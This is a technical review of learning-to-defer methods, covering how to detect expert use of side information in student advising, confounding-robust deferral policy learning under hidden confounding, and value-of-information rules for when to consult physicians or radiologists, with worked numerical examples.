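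The study's causal graph resembles the earlier diagram of the deferral system but adds one arrow, from the advisor's action H to the student's outcome Y. X is administrative data, and U might be something the student says in a meeting.

*Discretion in the Loop* gives a real example of U. A student had a medical condition that made long walks difficult, so the advisor put together a schedule of classes in nearby buildings. The paper calls an action like this "expertly targeted" if it meets three conditions. H, U and Y are each 0 or 1, and do(H = 1) means that someone sets the action to 1 regardless of what the advisor would have chosen.

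1. The action is effective, meaning that it improves the outcome for this student:
P(Y = 1 | do(H = 1), x, u) > P(Y = 1 | do(H = 0), x, u).
2. The action is targeted, meaning that the side information makes the advisor more likely to take it:
P(H = 1 | do(U = u), x) > P(H = 1 | do(U = 1 − u), x).
3. The action is effective because of the targeting. If Δ(u) is the difference between the two sides of condition 1, then Δ(u) > Δ(1 − u).

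The schedule meets all three conditions if it helped the student, if the advisor would have been less likely to suggest it to a student without the medical condition, and if such a student would have gained less from it. A course that gives everyone top marks would fail the third condition, because it would help any student equally.

Whether an action counts as targeted depends on how we define it. If advisors recommend a schedule to every student, "recommending a schedule" is not targeted, even when each schedule reflects what the advisor learned about that student.

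### Why records alone cannot establish expert targeting

*Discretion in the Loop* proves that no analysis of X, H and Y alone can show that an action was expertly targeted. The proof constructs two causal models that produce identical data, but only one meets the definition of expert targeting. Invented numbers can illustrate the idea for students with identical records. Half of them receive help, and Y is 1 if a student gets good grades.

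| | Expertly targeted help | Help at random | Help with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | 80% of students with a hidden need, 20% of the others | Half of the students, by chance | The more motivated half |
| What it does | Raises the chance of good grades from 30% to 70% for students with the need; the others have 70% either way | Raises everyone's chance from 62% to 70% | Nothing; motivated students have a 70% chance and the others 62% |
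| Good grades with help | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Good grades without help | 62% | 62% | 62% |

In the first column, half of the students have the hidden need. A university would see the same records in all three situations, so collecting more of them would only make the 70% and 62% estimates more precise. Because advising is meant to change the outcome, a link between H and Y given X could come from the help rather than from side information.

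### Why good help can look harmful

Advisors often concentrate on students in trouble, which can make their help look harmful. Suppose again that half of the students have a hidden need, and that advisors help 80% of these students and 20% of the others. This time the help raises the chance of good grades from 30% to 50% for students with the need and leaves it at 80% for the others. Good grades then go to 56% of the students who receive help and 70% of those who don't. The help appears to lower the chance of good grades by 14 points, even though it raises the chance by 20 points for students with the need and lowers it for no one.

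Side information creates this illusion. If the records included the need, the university could compare students with the need who got help to those who didn't, and would see the benefit of the help. Because the need is missing from the records, a university that trained a model on them might conclude that it should stop offering the help.

The example also shows why dependence between H and Y given X is necessary for expert targeting only under an assumption called causal faithfulness. Expert targeting requires that the action affects the outcome and that U influences the action, and both normally leave H and Y correlated given X. But the two influences can cancel out. If the help raised the chance for students in need to 67.5% instead of 50%, exactly 70% of students would get good grades with or without help, and the records would show no connection. Causal faithfulness rules out such exact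 cancellation, which *Discretion in the Loop* treats as rare. Near-cancellation could still be a problem. If the help raised the chance to 65%, the two rates would be 68% and 70%, and a test would need thousands of students to detect the difference.

Even without faithfulness, a dependence implies that the action changes the outcome for at least some students, that advisors' choices depend on something outside X, or both. It does not show that the action improves the outcome.

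### Twenty interventions at Georgia State

Five advisors held 5,269 meetings with students in the program during the first four years. After each meeting, they recorded which of 20 interventions they had used, such as correcting a schedule or suggesting career counseling. Removing students with missing data left 424 students, 3,507 meetings and 8,385 interventions.

They then applied an adapted ExpertTest to each intervention. Because good help can accompany bad outcomes, they ran each test in both directions, for a total of 40 tests per outcome, and corrected for the number of tests. The main outcomes were whether the student had a grade average of at least 3.5 in the same term and whether the student was still enrolled in the next term. Five interventions passed at p < 0.05.

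| Intervention | Outcome | Students who received it did | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop a degree plan | Grades | Better | 0.040 |
| Schedule an appointment | Grades | Worse | 0.040 |
| Correct the schedule | Grades | Worse | 0.050 |
| Discuss problems with progress | Grades | Worse | 0.050 |
| Recommend a schedule | Still enrolled | Better | 0.040 |

These five account for 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions, hence the estimate that two in three were plausibly targeted using side information. The estimate counts every use of an intervention that passed the test, even though advisors routinely recommended a schedule to most students. It could also leave out good judgment in rare interventions, for which the test has few informative swaps. First-year interventions were not significantly associated with whether students graduated or were still enrolled after four years.

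The features used for pairing are a more serious limitation. X contained the term of the meeting and what the university knew about students when they first enrolled, except their race and ethnicity. It did not include grades from earlier terms. Suppose two students looked alike on arrival but one later failed several courses. An advisor who told that student to correct their schedule would appear to have side information, even though the failed courses were in the university's database and a model could have used them.

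### What the advisors' comments add

Advisors had also written 1,888 free-text comments, and 1,594 remained after the same cleaning. The researchers read them for the reasons behind the five interventions. Many included details that would be hard to find in administrative data. One student was in college mainly because of pressure from their father, so the advisor looked for classes that might inspire the student.

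Advisors also weighed similar information differently for different students. One student felt uncomfortable in a math course and wanted to take it in the summer. The advisor agreed because the student had already taken two summer classes. Another student wanted a break from math but needed the credits, and the advisor urged them to enroll anyway. A rule that recorded only whether students wanted to postpone math would treat these two cases the same.

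The comments support the view that some interventions look harmful because they go to students in trouble. The researchers counted 166 reasons for telling a student to schedule an appointment, and 109 of them concerned low engagement, most often that the student had not booked a meeting or had missed one. It is more plausible that missed meetings are a sign of coming bad grades than that inviting a student to a meeting causes bad grades. But a university could record missed meetings automatically and add them to X, so a model could easily have this side information.

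For schedule recommendations, the comments suggest another explanation. Students often asked for help planning the next term, and those who ask probably already intend to return. The recommendation would then correlate with staying enrolled even if it had no effect. *Discretion in the Loop* calls this nuisance confounding, though it concedes that recognizing when a student wants help may itself take skill.

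The comments can show that advisors acted on side information, which is the second condition for expert targeting. They can't establish the other two, because an advisor's reason for an action doesn't show what would have happened to the student without the action. To establish those, a university would need to randomize some of the actions, for example by giving optional help to a random half of the students advisors recommend for it and a random half of the rest. If the help benefited recommended students more than others with similar records, that would be direct evidence of expert judgment.

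## Learning a deferral policy from decisions shaped by hidden information

Many systems have to recommend an action, such as giving a patient a drug, instead of predicting an outcome. Their training records show what happened after the action the expert chose, but not what would have happened after a different one, so they don't show which action was right. If the expert used side information, the patients who got the drug also differ from the others in ways that the records omit. This is why good help looked harmful in the advising example. A deferral system has to use such records to learn both a policy that picks an action from X and a router that decides when to leave the choice to the expert.

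### Potential outcomes, propensity scores and Γ

Every patient has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is what happens if the patient receives the treatment, and Y(0) is what happens if not. Let H be 1 if the expert treated the patient and 0 otherwise. The records contain only

Y = Y(H),

so for a treated patient, Y(0) is missing for good.

The propensity score is the chance that the expert treats a patient with given features:

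e(x) = P(H = 1 | X = x).

A hospital can estimate this from its records. But the expert also responded to U, so the patient's actual chance of treatment was

e(x, u) = P(H = 1 | X = x, U = u),

which nobody can estimate without seeing U.

Hidden confounding means that U influenced both the expert's action and the outcome. If its influence could be of any size, the records would reveal little about what the treatment does. Most work on deferral therefore uses a limit that Tan proposed in 2006, called the marginal sensitivity model:

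1/Γ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Γ.

Each bracket is the odds of treatment, meaning the chance of treatment divided by the chance of no treatment. The hidden facts can multiply or divide these odds by at most Γ. If the expert treats half of the patients with certain features, the odds for that group are 1. With Γ = 4, the odds for any one of these patients can lie between 1/4 and 4, so the chance of treatment can lie between 20% and 80%. With Γ = 1, the chance must be 50% for all of them.

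### A treatment that looks better than it is

*Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2025) gives a small example in which ignoring the hidden variable U leads a system to replace an expert it should keep. All patients have the same features, half have U = 1, and lower outcomes are better.

| | U = 1 | U = 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome if treated | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Outcome if not treated | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
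| Chance that the expert treats | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Expert's average outcome | −1.6 | −0.8 | −1.2 |

A policy that sees only X can do no better than treat everyone, which gives an average of −1. The expert achieves −1.2 by treating mostly the patients who benefit.

The records make treating everyone look better than it is. The two groups are the same size, and the expert treats 80% of patients with U = 1 and 20% of those with U = 0, so 80% of treated patients have U = 1. Their average recorded outcome is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 0 = −1.6. A learner that ignores hidden confounding takes this as the result of treating everyone, finds it better than the expert's −1.2, and automates the decision. The hospital then gets −1. With a better expert, automation would appear to have a larger advantage. An expert who always chose correctly would average −1.5, but the learner would estimate −2 for treating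 everyone.

The figure of −1.2 is reliable, because it is simply the average of the outcomes that followed the expert's decisions. Only the value of the treatment is in doubt. To correct it, we would weight each treated patient by 1 divided by their chance of treatment, so that a patient with a 20% chance stands for five people and one with an 80% chance stands for 1.25. Without U, we don't know who had which chance. But if Γ = 4, every weight must lie between 1.25 and 5. The worst case gives the good outcomes the smallest weight and the bad outcomes the largest:

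[0.8 × 1.25 × (−2) + 0.2 × 5 × 0] / [0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5] = −2/2 = −1.

This is worse than −1.2, so the system defers. The worst case equals the true value here because U shifts the expert's odds by exactly the factor of 4 that Γ allows. If the hospital had assumed Γ = 2, the worst case would have been −1.33, and the system would still have automated the decision. It starts to defer when Γ exceeds about 2.7.

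### Worst-case reweighting

Gao and Yin extend this reasoning to many features and several possible actions. Let w be 1 divided by the estimated chance, given X, of the action the expert took. The true weight W then satisfies

1 + (w − 1)/Γ ≤ W ≤ 1 + Γ·(w − 1).

This is the bound on the odds in another form, since W − 1 is the odds against the action the expert took.

Let r(X) be the probability of deferring, π(h | X) the policy's probability of choosing action h, and C(X) the cost of the expert's time. The hospital also names a baseline policy π₀ that it wants to beat, such as never treating. Gao and Yin choose r and π to minimize the largest value that

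E[r(X)·(Y + C(X))] + Σ_h E_h[((1 − r(X))·π(h | X) − π₀(h | X))·Y]

can take within the limits on the weights. E_h is the weighted average over past patients who received action h. The first term credits deferred cases with the expert's recorded outcomes, and the second compares the policy's results on the cases it keeps with the baseline's results. Training repeats two steps.

1. Find the worst weights for the current router and policy. Among patients who received the same action, those who add most to the total get their largest allowed weight and the rest get their smallest, so the algorithm only has to find the cutoff.
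2. Hold these weights fixed and adjust the router and the policy together to lower the total.

Adjusting them together lets the router hand over cases where the worst case is bad, while the policy concentrates on the cases it keeps.

Copying the baseline and never deferring gives a total of zero, so the best total is never above zero. If the best total is clearly below zero, the system will improve on the baseline, provided Γ is large enough and there are enough data. In the example, with Γ = 4, never treating could average −0.94 at best, so deferring to the expert improves on it by at least 0.26. A second version of the objective uses the expert as the baseline, and Gao and Yin suggest checking that the system improves on both baselines.

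Their guarantee for a limited number of patients is too loose to use as a numerical check. Suppose outcomes lie between −1 and 1, every action has at least a 10% chance of being chosen, and the hospital has 10,000 patients. At 95% confidence, the allowance for sampling error is about 20, or ten times the range of outcomes.

Experts may also differ in what they see. A physician who examines patients could have a much larger Γ than one who only reads their files. Gao and Yin's personalized version gives each expert a separate bound and sends each case either to the policy or to a particular expert. The method requires records of who decided each case, and it assumes that past assignments depended only on X. Otherwise, a physician who received easier patients would look more skilled.

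### Tests with simulated experts

Gao and Yin compared their system with four alternatives: the experts alone, a policy trained by ordinary reweighting, a worst-case policy by Kallus and Zhou that cannot defer, and a deferral system that assumes no hidden confounding.

In the main simulation, patients had five recorded features, and the expert could see from U which action was better. The true Γ was about 12, so for a patient with an even chance of treatment given X, the expert made the right choice 92% of the time. The new system beat the experts when the assumed Γ was near the true value. The worst-case policy without deferral almost never beat them. When three simulated experts had Γ values of about 2.7, 12 and 55, choosing among them improved results further.

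Two other tests combined real features with simulated decisions, one using 10,459 applications for home-equity credit and the other using 7,288 stroke patients from a trial who had received aspirin, alone or with heparin. In both, two of the three simulated experts had a Γ of about 1.1 and the third had a Γ of about 2.7. The new methods did best when the researchers set these values correctly. When the researchers set Γ to 2.7 for every expert, the methods did less well but still improved on never treating. The deferral system that ignored hidden confounding did not consistently improve on never treating in the stroke data.

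Only one test used real human judgments, from five annotators who labeled sentences as scientific or not. Gao and Yin created the confounding by deleting the 20% of cases with the highest outcomes from one group and the 20% with the lowest from the other. The result shows that the method can cope with distorted records, but not that it can find people with useful side information, because the distortion had nothing to do with what the annotators knew.

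A related limitation is that U was the right answer in the simulations, so a larger Γ automatically meant a better expert. This need not be true of real side information.

### Turning bounds on outcomes into deferral costs

Reweighting can be unstable when a few patients get very large weights. In *When to Act and When to Ask*, Ghoummaid and Shalit (2024) present CARED (Causal Action Recommendation with Expert Deferral), a method that instead starts from upper and lower bounds on the average outcome of each action.

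They calculate the bounds with a procedure by Oprescu, Dorn and colleagues (2023), in *B-Learner*. The records show how treated patients did under treatment, so only the untreated patients' results under treatment are missing. For a given x, the highest average these could have is

(1/Γ) · (average outcome of the treated) + (1 − 1/Γ) · (average of the highest 1/(Γ + 1) of their outcomes).

In Gao and Yin's example with Γ = 4, the highest fifth of outcomes among treated patients are all 0. The untreated half would therefore have averaged at most ¼ × (−1.6) = −0.4 under treatment. Averaging this with the treated half's −1.6 gives −1, the same worst case as before. The same method gives −1.75 as the best case for treating everyone, and a range from −0.875 to −0.5 for treating no one.

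A simple rule defers only when the bounds do not settle which action is better on average. In this example, the two ranges do not overlap, so the rule treats everyone and gets −1. Treating everyone is better than treating no one, but the rule does not compare either option with deferring to the expert.

CARED does make that comparison. Its formulas assume that higher outcomes are better, so we reverse the signs. Treating everyone is then worth 1 to 1.75, and treating no one is worth 0.5 to 0.875. The cost of an action is the best possible value of the other action minus the action's own worst possible value. The cost of deferring is the worst possible value of the action the expert rejected, minus the recorded outcome.

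| Option | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.875 − 1 | −0.125 |
| Do not treat | 1.75 − 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Defer, where the expert treated | 0.5 − 1.6 | −1.1 |
| Defer, where the expert did not treat | 1 − 0.8 | 0.2 |

Because the expert treated half of the patients, the average cost of deferring is −0.45. This is the lowest cost, so CARED defers. These costs then replace the true labels in Mozannar and Sontag's method, which treats "defer" as an extra label.

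Ghoummaid and Shalit call this version conservative. Their optimistic version uses the best possible value of the rejected action, which raises the average cost of deferring. In this example, that cost would be 0.11, so the system would treat everyone and do worse than the expert. Ghoummaid and Shalit let the user choose between the two versions.

They also prove that the option with the lowest loss for a past case is at least as good as what the expert did. The proof requires the bounds to contain that patient's own two potential outcomes, but the bounds describe averages. In the example, treatment is worth 2 or 0 to any individual, and both values lie outside the range from 1 to 1.75, so no patient meets the condition. The proof also uses the expert's action and its result in that case, neither of which is available when routing a new patient.

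On Gao and Yin's simulated data, with 2,000 training cases, CARED beat the expert at every assumed value of Γ, while Gao and Yin's method did so only near the true value. The second test used features from a trial of child care and home visits for premature infants, with simulated outcomes and one feature hidden. Ghoummaid and Shalit made their simulated expert perfect whenever the mother had worked during pregnancy, which was true in 59% of cases. Averaged over 1,000 versions of the data, CARED did best when it deferred about 60% of cases.

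This match suggests that CARED can learn where an expert is strong. But the mother's work was a recorded feature, so the router had the information it needed to identify exactly which cases to hand over. The test does not show what happens when the expert's advantage depends on information the router lacks.

### Deferring when the bounds overlap

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding* that CARED's deferral cost depends on single recorded outcomes, which are partly due to chance. In their example, higher outcomes are better, not treating is worth 5 to 15, and treating is worth 8 to 18. If the expert treats, the deferral cost is 5 − 17 = −12 when the outcome is 17 and 5 − 9 = −4 when it is 9.

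Their method leaves the recorded outcome out of the training target. If I₀ and I₁ are the ranges for the two actions, the target probability of deferring is

(length of the overlap of I₀ and I₁) / (length of the whole range they cover).

In the example, this is 7/13, or 0.54. The two actions have separate probabilities, here 0.61 for treating and 0.39 for not treating, which depend on the midpoints of the ranges. The system picks the option with the largest of the three numbers, so it would treat this patient despite the overlap. When the two ranges are equally wide, a system that matches its targets defers only if they overlap by at least about 60%.

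The target is more stable but no longer contains any information about how good the expert is. In Gao and Yin's example, the ranges do not overlap, so the target probability of deferring is zero and the system treats everyone. Raising Γ would not change this, because the overlap never exceeds about 7%. Noise in single outcomes is also a weaker objection than it seems, because training averages over many cases and these outcomes are the only evidence of how well the expert does.

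Li and colleagues nevertheless report good results on the same two kinds of data. In the simulation, their method had lower regret than nearly all the other learned policies at most assumed values of Γ. On 200 versions of the infant data, it achieved a higher value than nearly all the other learned policies while deferring less than a third as often as CARED. If a system does this well while rarely asking the expert, the recorded features probably contain most of what it needs, so these data are a weak test of side information.

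The two papers' results for CARED also differ. Ghoummaid and Shalit found it robust to a wrong Γ in the simulation, while Li and colleagues found that its performance fell considerably when Γ was far from the true value. Both used simulated data of the same design, so the difference may come from how each group implemented or tuned the method. A hospital shouldn't rely on that robustness until someone has explained the difference.

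### An expert can respond to U and still choose badly

Hidden confounding shows that U influenced the expert, but not that the expert used U well. If we reverse the expert's behavior in Gao and Yin's example, the expert treats 20% of the patients who benefit and 80% of those who don't. Γ is still 4, but the expert's average outcome is now −0.3, far worse than the −1 from treating everyone.

The table shows what each rule would do in the two situations with Γ = 4.

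| | Informed expert | Misguided expert |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's average outcome | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| True result of treating everyone | −1 | −1 |
| Better choice | Defer | Treat everyone |
| Worst-case comparison from the example | Defers | Defers |
| CARED, conservative | Defers | Defers |
| CARED, optimistic | Treats everyone | Treats everyone |
| Overlap of the bounds | Treats everyone | Treats everyone |

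Every rule makes the same choice for both experts, so each rule is wrong for one of them. Gao and Yin's full objective, with never treating as its baseline, would avoid deferring to the misguided expert, but it would fall back on treating no one, which scores −0.5.

More records would not show whether deferring to the expert is better than treating everyone. Given the misguided expert's records, treating everyone could score anywhere from −1 to −0.25, and the expert's score of −0.3 lies inside this range. Given the informed expert's records, the range is −1.75 to −1, which contains that expert's score of −1.2. In both cases, the choice depends on how the rule handles risk.

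Some hidden confounders are unknown even to the expert. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes hidden factors that the expert observes from those that affect the expert's actions unobserved. An unnoticed change in a physician's alertness might be of the second kind, if it made the physician treat fewer patients and also worsened the patients' care. Such a change would raise Γ, but it would not be a reason to defer to the physician.

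A misguided expert's choices can still be informative. If the hospital asked the misguided expert for a decision and did the opposite, it would get −1.2. In *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026) note that the best use of an expert's choice can be to reverse it. They also propose policies for treatment over time that follow the expert until switching to an algorithm is better. When to switch depends on the patient's history and the expert's earlier choices.

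A trial could show whether to follow or reverse an expert if it first recorded the treatment the expert would have chosen and then assigned treatment at random, but few trials do this. Laurendeau and colleagues give the example of a trial of 630 patients with chronic back pain. Its data can identify the best policy based on recorded features, but they don't include what the physicians would have recommended.

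### Choosing Γ

Γ depends on e(x, u), so nobody can calculate it from the records. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) bases it on policymakers' prior beliefs about how strong the confounding is. The choice matters a great deal because, in Gao and Yin's worst-case comparison, a larger Γ makes the policy look worse but leaves the expert's recorded average unchanged. In their example, the worst case for treating everyone worsens from −1.33 at Γ = 2 to −1 at Γ = 4 and −0.57 at Γ = 10. A cautious hospital that sets Γ very high will defer nearly every case, even to experts who have no extra information. On the infant data, CARED's results also moved toward the expert's as Γ grew.

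One common approach is to use recorded features to choose Γ. Suppose physicians treat half of a group of otherwise similar patients but two-thirds of those over 70. Knowing that a patient is over 70 then raises the odds of treatment from 1 to 2. If the hospital believes that no unrecorded fact matters more than age, it might set Γ = 2. Gao and Yin suggest this method, and *Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) builds the comparison into its definition of Γ as a limit on the ratio of unmeasured to measured confounding. But an expert's most useful side information may well matter more than anything in the file. In Gao and Yin's example, setting Γ = 2 would lead the system to replace the informed expert.

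Oprescu and colleagues mention working backward by finding the Γ at which the decision changes and asking whether confounding that strong is plausible. In the example, that value is about 2.7, so the hospital would ask whether something the physicians see could raise the odds of treatment from even to 2.7 to 1. Physicians may find that question easier to answer than being asked to name a value of Γ.

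A randomized trial provides evidence about Γ. In *Hidden yet quantifiable*, De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023) calculate the range of average treatment effects consistent with the records at a given Γ. If the effect found in the trial lies outside that range, that Γ is too small. Repeating the test for different values gives a lower limit on Γ. They warn that a value of Γ based on recorded features alone can be arbitrarily far from the truth.

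The lower limit can be too low for deferral, though. In Gao and Yin's example, the estimated effect of treatment on the average outcome would be −0.5 from a trial but is −0.8 from the records. A Γ of about 2.2 is enough to explain this gap, but the true value is 4, and at 2.2 the system would still replace the expert. A hospital with such a trial would not need Γ here, because it could compare the trial's result for treating everyone (−1) with the expert's result in the records (−1.2). This comparison assumes that the trial's patients resemble the hospital's own, and it requires enough trial patients at each value of X.

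Γ is also a crude summary because it limits the largest shift for any patient. If one patient in a thousand has a hidden condition that makes treatment almost certain, Γ must be very large even though U hardly affects anyone else. *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models* (2022) proposes limiting the average strength of confounding instead.

Ghoummaid and Shalit suggest that a hospital could avoid the problem by choosing the Γ that produces a deferral rate its staff can handle. This is practical, but Γ is then chosen to control workload rather than to reflect a belief about confounding, so the guarantees that depend on a correct Γ would no longer apply.

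### Crediting the expert with past results

All three methods evaluate deferral using the outcomes that followed the expert's past decisions. Gao and Yin average these outcomes directly, and CARED subtracts each one from the cost of deferring. Li and colleagues leave them out of the training target but still use a deferred case's recorded outcome when they calculate a policy's value. Like the standard deferral rule, using recorded outcomes captures the benefit of U without anyone having to observe it.

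It also assumes that the expert will decide the same way in the future. Ghoummaid and Shalit acknowledge that their method cannot accommodate a different expert, and that deploying the system may change how the existing experts behave. In Gao and Yin's example, a remote physician who cannot see U but still treats half of the patients would average −0.75, which is worse than treating everyone. The system would still defer to that physician, as the router does in the pallor example.

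## When the expert's information is worth the cost of asking

An expert may have information that the model lacks and still not be worth consulting. A consultation takes time, and it helps the patient only if the answer could change what the hospital does.

### A better forecast can leave the decision unchanged

Suppose a model gives a patient with stomach bleeding a 30% chance of needing hospital care, and the hospital admits patients whose chance is above 50%. The hospital would send the patient home based on the model's estimate alone, but a physician examines the patient first. The physician says "admit" in half of such cases, which raises the estimate to 45%, and "discharge" in the rest, which lowers it to 15%.

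Using the physician's answer to predict 45% or 15%, instead of 30% for everyone, lowers the mean squared error from 0.21 to about 0.19. But both predictions are below 50%, so the examination doesn't change the decision to send the patient home.

The 50% threshold comes from the hospital's priorities. Let a correct discharge be worth 1, a correct admission G and any error 0. If p is the chance that the patient needs care, admitting is better when p·G > 1 − p, or

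p > 1/(1 + G).

With G = 1 the threshold is 50%. With G = 1.5 it falls to 40%, so a physician's answer that raises the estimate from 30% to 45% now gets the patient admitted. The answer has become useful because the hospital cares more about missed admissions.

Deferring to the physician can even reduce accuracy. With G = 1, sending all these patients home is right 70% of the time, while following the physician's answer is right in 0.5 × 45% + 0.5 × 85% = 65% of cases. Deferral therefore loses 5 percentage points, whereas a system that receives the answer but can ignore it loses nothing. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the same distinction by defining a signal's value as what it is worth when used optimally, since people may misread a signal or give it too much weight.

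### Value of information and boundary regret

Let b be the model's belief about the outcome, and let R(a, b) be the expected reward of action a if b is correct. Write V(b) for the largest expected reward available at b, and a* for the action that achieves it. After the expert answers H, the belief becomes b_H. The value of information is the expected gain from hearing H before acting:

VoI = E[V(b_H)] − V(b).

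Shah and colleagues express this through what they call boundary regret, the loss from keeping the model's action after hearing the expert:

BR(H) = V(b_H) − R(a*, b_H).

The boundary is the belief at which the best action changes. Boundary regret is zero unless the expert's answer moves the belief across it.

The value of information equals the expected boundary regret, and the proof takes two steps. First, the possible updated beliefs must average to the original one, as 45% and 15% average to 30%. Second, the expected reward of a fixed action is linear in the belief, so its average over the updated beliefs is its reward at the original belief: E[R(a*, b_H)] = R(a*, b) = V(b). Substituting this for V(b) gives

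VoI = E[V(b_H)] − E[R(a*, b_H)] = E[BR(H)].

With G = 1.5, the model chooses discharge, which is worth 0.70. If the physician says "admit," admission is worth 0.45 × 1.5 = 0.675 and discharge only 0.55, so keeping the model's action loses 0.125. If the physician says "discharge," keeping the model's action loses nothing. The average loss is 0.0625. Computing the value of information directly gives the same figure, (0.675 + 0.85)/2 − 0.70 = 0.0625.

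Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of a classical identity. Their contribution is to turn it into a score for each case and each reader. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) proves that, in general, information is worthless exactly when some action that was best beforehand remains best after every possible answer. In the paper's example, three actions have payoffs of 3, 2 and 0 in one state of the world and 0, 2 and 2.5 in the other. The middle action is best whenever the probability of the second state is between 1/3 and 4/5. A signal that moves this probability up or down by 0.1 is therefore worth nothing to someone who starts at 1/2, but it is worth 0.15 to someone who starts at 1/3, where two actions are equally good.

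Physicians have long applied this reasoning to diagnostic tests. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Pauker and Kassirer split the treatment threshold in two. The physician neither tests nor treats when the chance of disease is below the lower threshold, and treats without testing when it is above the upper one. An expert's opinion can take the place of the test. Suppose a radiologist correctly identifies 80% of patients with a disease and 90% of those without it. A positive answer multiplies the odds of disease by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and a negative one multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. If treatment starts at 50%, the answer can change the decision only for patients whose initial chance of disease is between 11% and 82%. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* gives the example of a patient above the upper threshold, for whom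 even a negative test would leave the chance of tuberculosis high enough to treat.

### Charging for the expert's time

The system must decide whether to ask before it knows the expert's answer. *Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) describes a rule for this that resembles the later score of Shah and colleagues. The system estimates the outcome given X, the expert's likely answer given X, and the outcome given both X and that answer. It then averages the best achievable reward over the possible answers and subtracts the cost of asking, c. It consults the expert if the result is higher than the reward it expects without asking. In the example with G = 1.5, it would consult the physician at a cost of 0.05 but not at 0.10.

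Training the three estimates together, with the cost included, worked at least as well as training them separately. On a task of classifying galaxy images, joint training cut the total of errors and query costs by 39% on average for the simplest model and about 9% for larger ones. The gains were smaller on 127 slides of lymph node tissue from women with a history of breast cancer. The pathologists made 68% of their errors in a region containing 10% of the slides. The jointly trained model made no errors in that region, while the separately trained one was wrong on 29% of the slides there.

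With two possible actions, a simple formula limits what any expert could be worth. *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity* (2026) derives it for experts who find out which of two repairs a failed workflow needs. Let g₁ be the advantage of admitting a patient who needs care and g₀ the advantage of discharging one who does not. Learning the truth for certain is then worth

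min{ p·g₁, (1 − p)·g₀ }.

For the patient with a 30% chance and equal rewards, this is 0.30, so a consultation that costs more than that is never worthwhile. The same paper treats expert time as a shared budget, so each unit of work has a cost and a long consultation has to achieve more than a short one.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies a system that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day and lets a reviewer's answer replace the model's. The paper sets the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1. If the reviewer is always right, a review is worthwhile when the chance that the model is wrong exceeds the cost of the review divided by the cost of the error. That threshold is 1% when the model predicts a safe day and 33% when it predicts a warm one.

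They also found that ranking the model's errors better did not lower the system's cost. Their estimator identified errors slightly better than the model's own confidence did, but it cost 0.567 per day, compared with 0.416 for a simple confidence rule. The estimator had to estimate risks close to 1% from 1,195 days of data, and it sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% for the simple rule.

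### The same readings under three reward schemes

Shah and colleagues measured how far predictive gain and decision value diverge on the 500 chest X-rays for which they had already found a large gain in prediction. For each of the 25 radiologist-condition pairs, they evaluated about 350 images. They calculated how much the radiologist's answer improved the prediction for each image, along with the image's boundary regret, and took the rank correlation between the two. They did this under three reward schemes, using the same fitted probabilities each time.

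| | Both correct answers worth 1 | Correct positive worth 5 | Correct negative worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a positive decision | 1/2 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Average correlation | +0.477 | −0.051 | −0.112 |
| Pairs with any boundary regret | 25 | 25 | 7 |
| Strongest disagreements with no boundary regret | 11.2% | 28.3% | 97.4% |

The "strongest disagreements" are the 10% of images where the model gave the radiologist's answer the lowest probability. Under the third scheme, almost none of them were worth reviewing, because the radiologist's answer hardly ever moved the probability across 5/6, though a hospital might think these images most need a second look.

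The correlation of −0.112 is based on only seven pairs because the other 18 had no boundary regret on any image. The negative sign under the second scheme is also unreliable. When the researchers extended the analysis to six versions of the model and eight radiologists, or 240 pairs, the three correlations were +0.470, +0.196 and −0.056. Predictive gain is clearly a worse guide to decision value when the threshold is far from 1/2, but the data do not show that the two are opposed.

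An expert's information can improve predictions without improving decisions. In one condition of a simulation, a safe action remained best whatever the expert said. The expert's signal lowered log-loss by 0.595, more than in the condition where it changed decisions, but its decision value was exactly zero.

An expert may also have little to change when the model is very accurate. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, with equal rewards, 96.2% of the strongest disagreements between classifiers and human annotators had no boundary regret.

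### Choosing which X-rays to review

Next, Shah and colleagues tested whether their score could direct a limited number of reviews. Each method ranked the X-rays before any radiologist's answer was available, and the system then used the answers only for the top-ranked X-rays. The table gives the average gain in reward per X-ray, compared with no review, when radiologists reviewed 10% of the images.

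| Ranking method | Equal rewards | Correct positive worth 5 | Correct negative worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected boundary regret | 0.0883 | 0.0999 | 0.0025 |
| Distance to the threshold | 0.0743 | 0.0965 | 0.0031 |
| Predictive expertise | 0.0455 | 0.0610 | 0.0000 |
| Learned deferral, logistic | 0.0289 | 0.0946 | 0.0008 |
| Learned deferral, small decision tree | 0.0800 | 0.0917 | 0.0019 |
| Random choice | 0.0392 | 0.0534 | 0.0007 |

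When rewards are equal, the gain is the increase in the share of correct decisions. Ten reviews per 100 X-rays added about 8.8 correct decisions with the new score and 7.4 with distance to the threshold, which does not account for what the radiologist might say. The new score did better in 24 of the 25 pairs and tied in the other.

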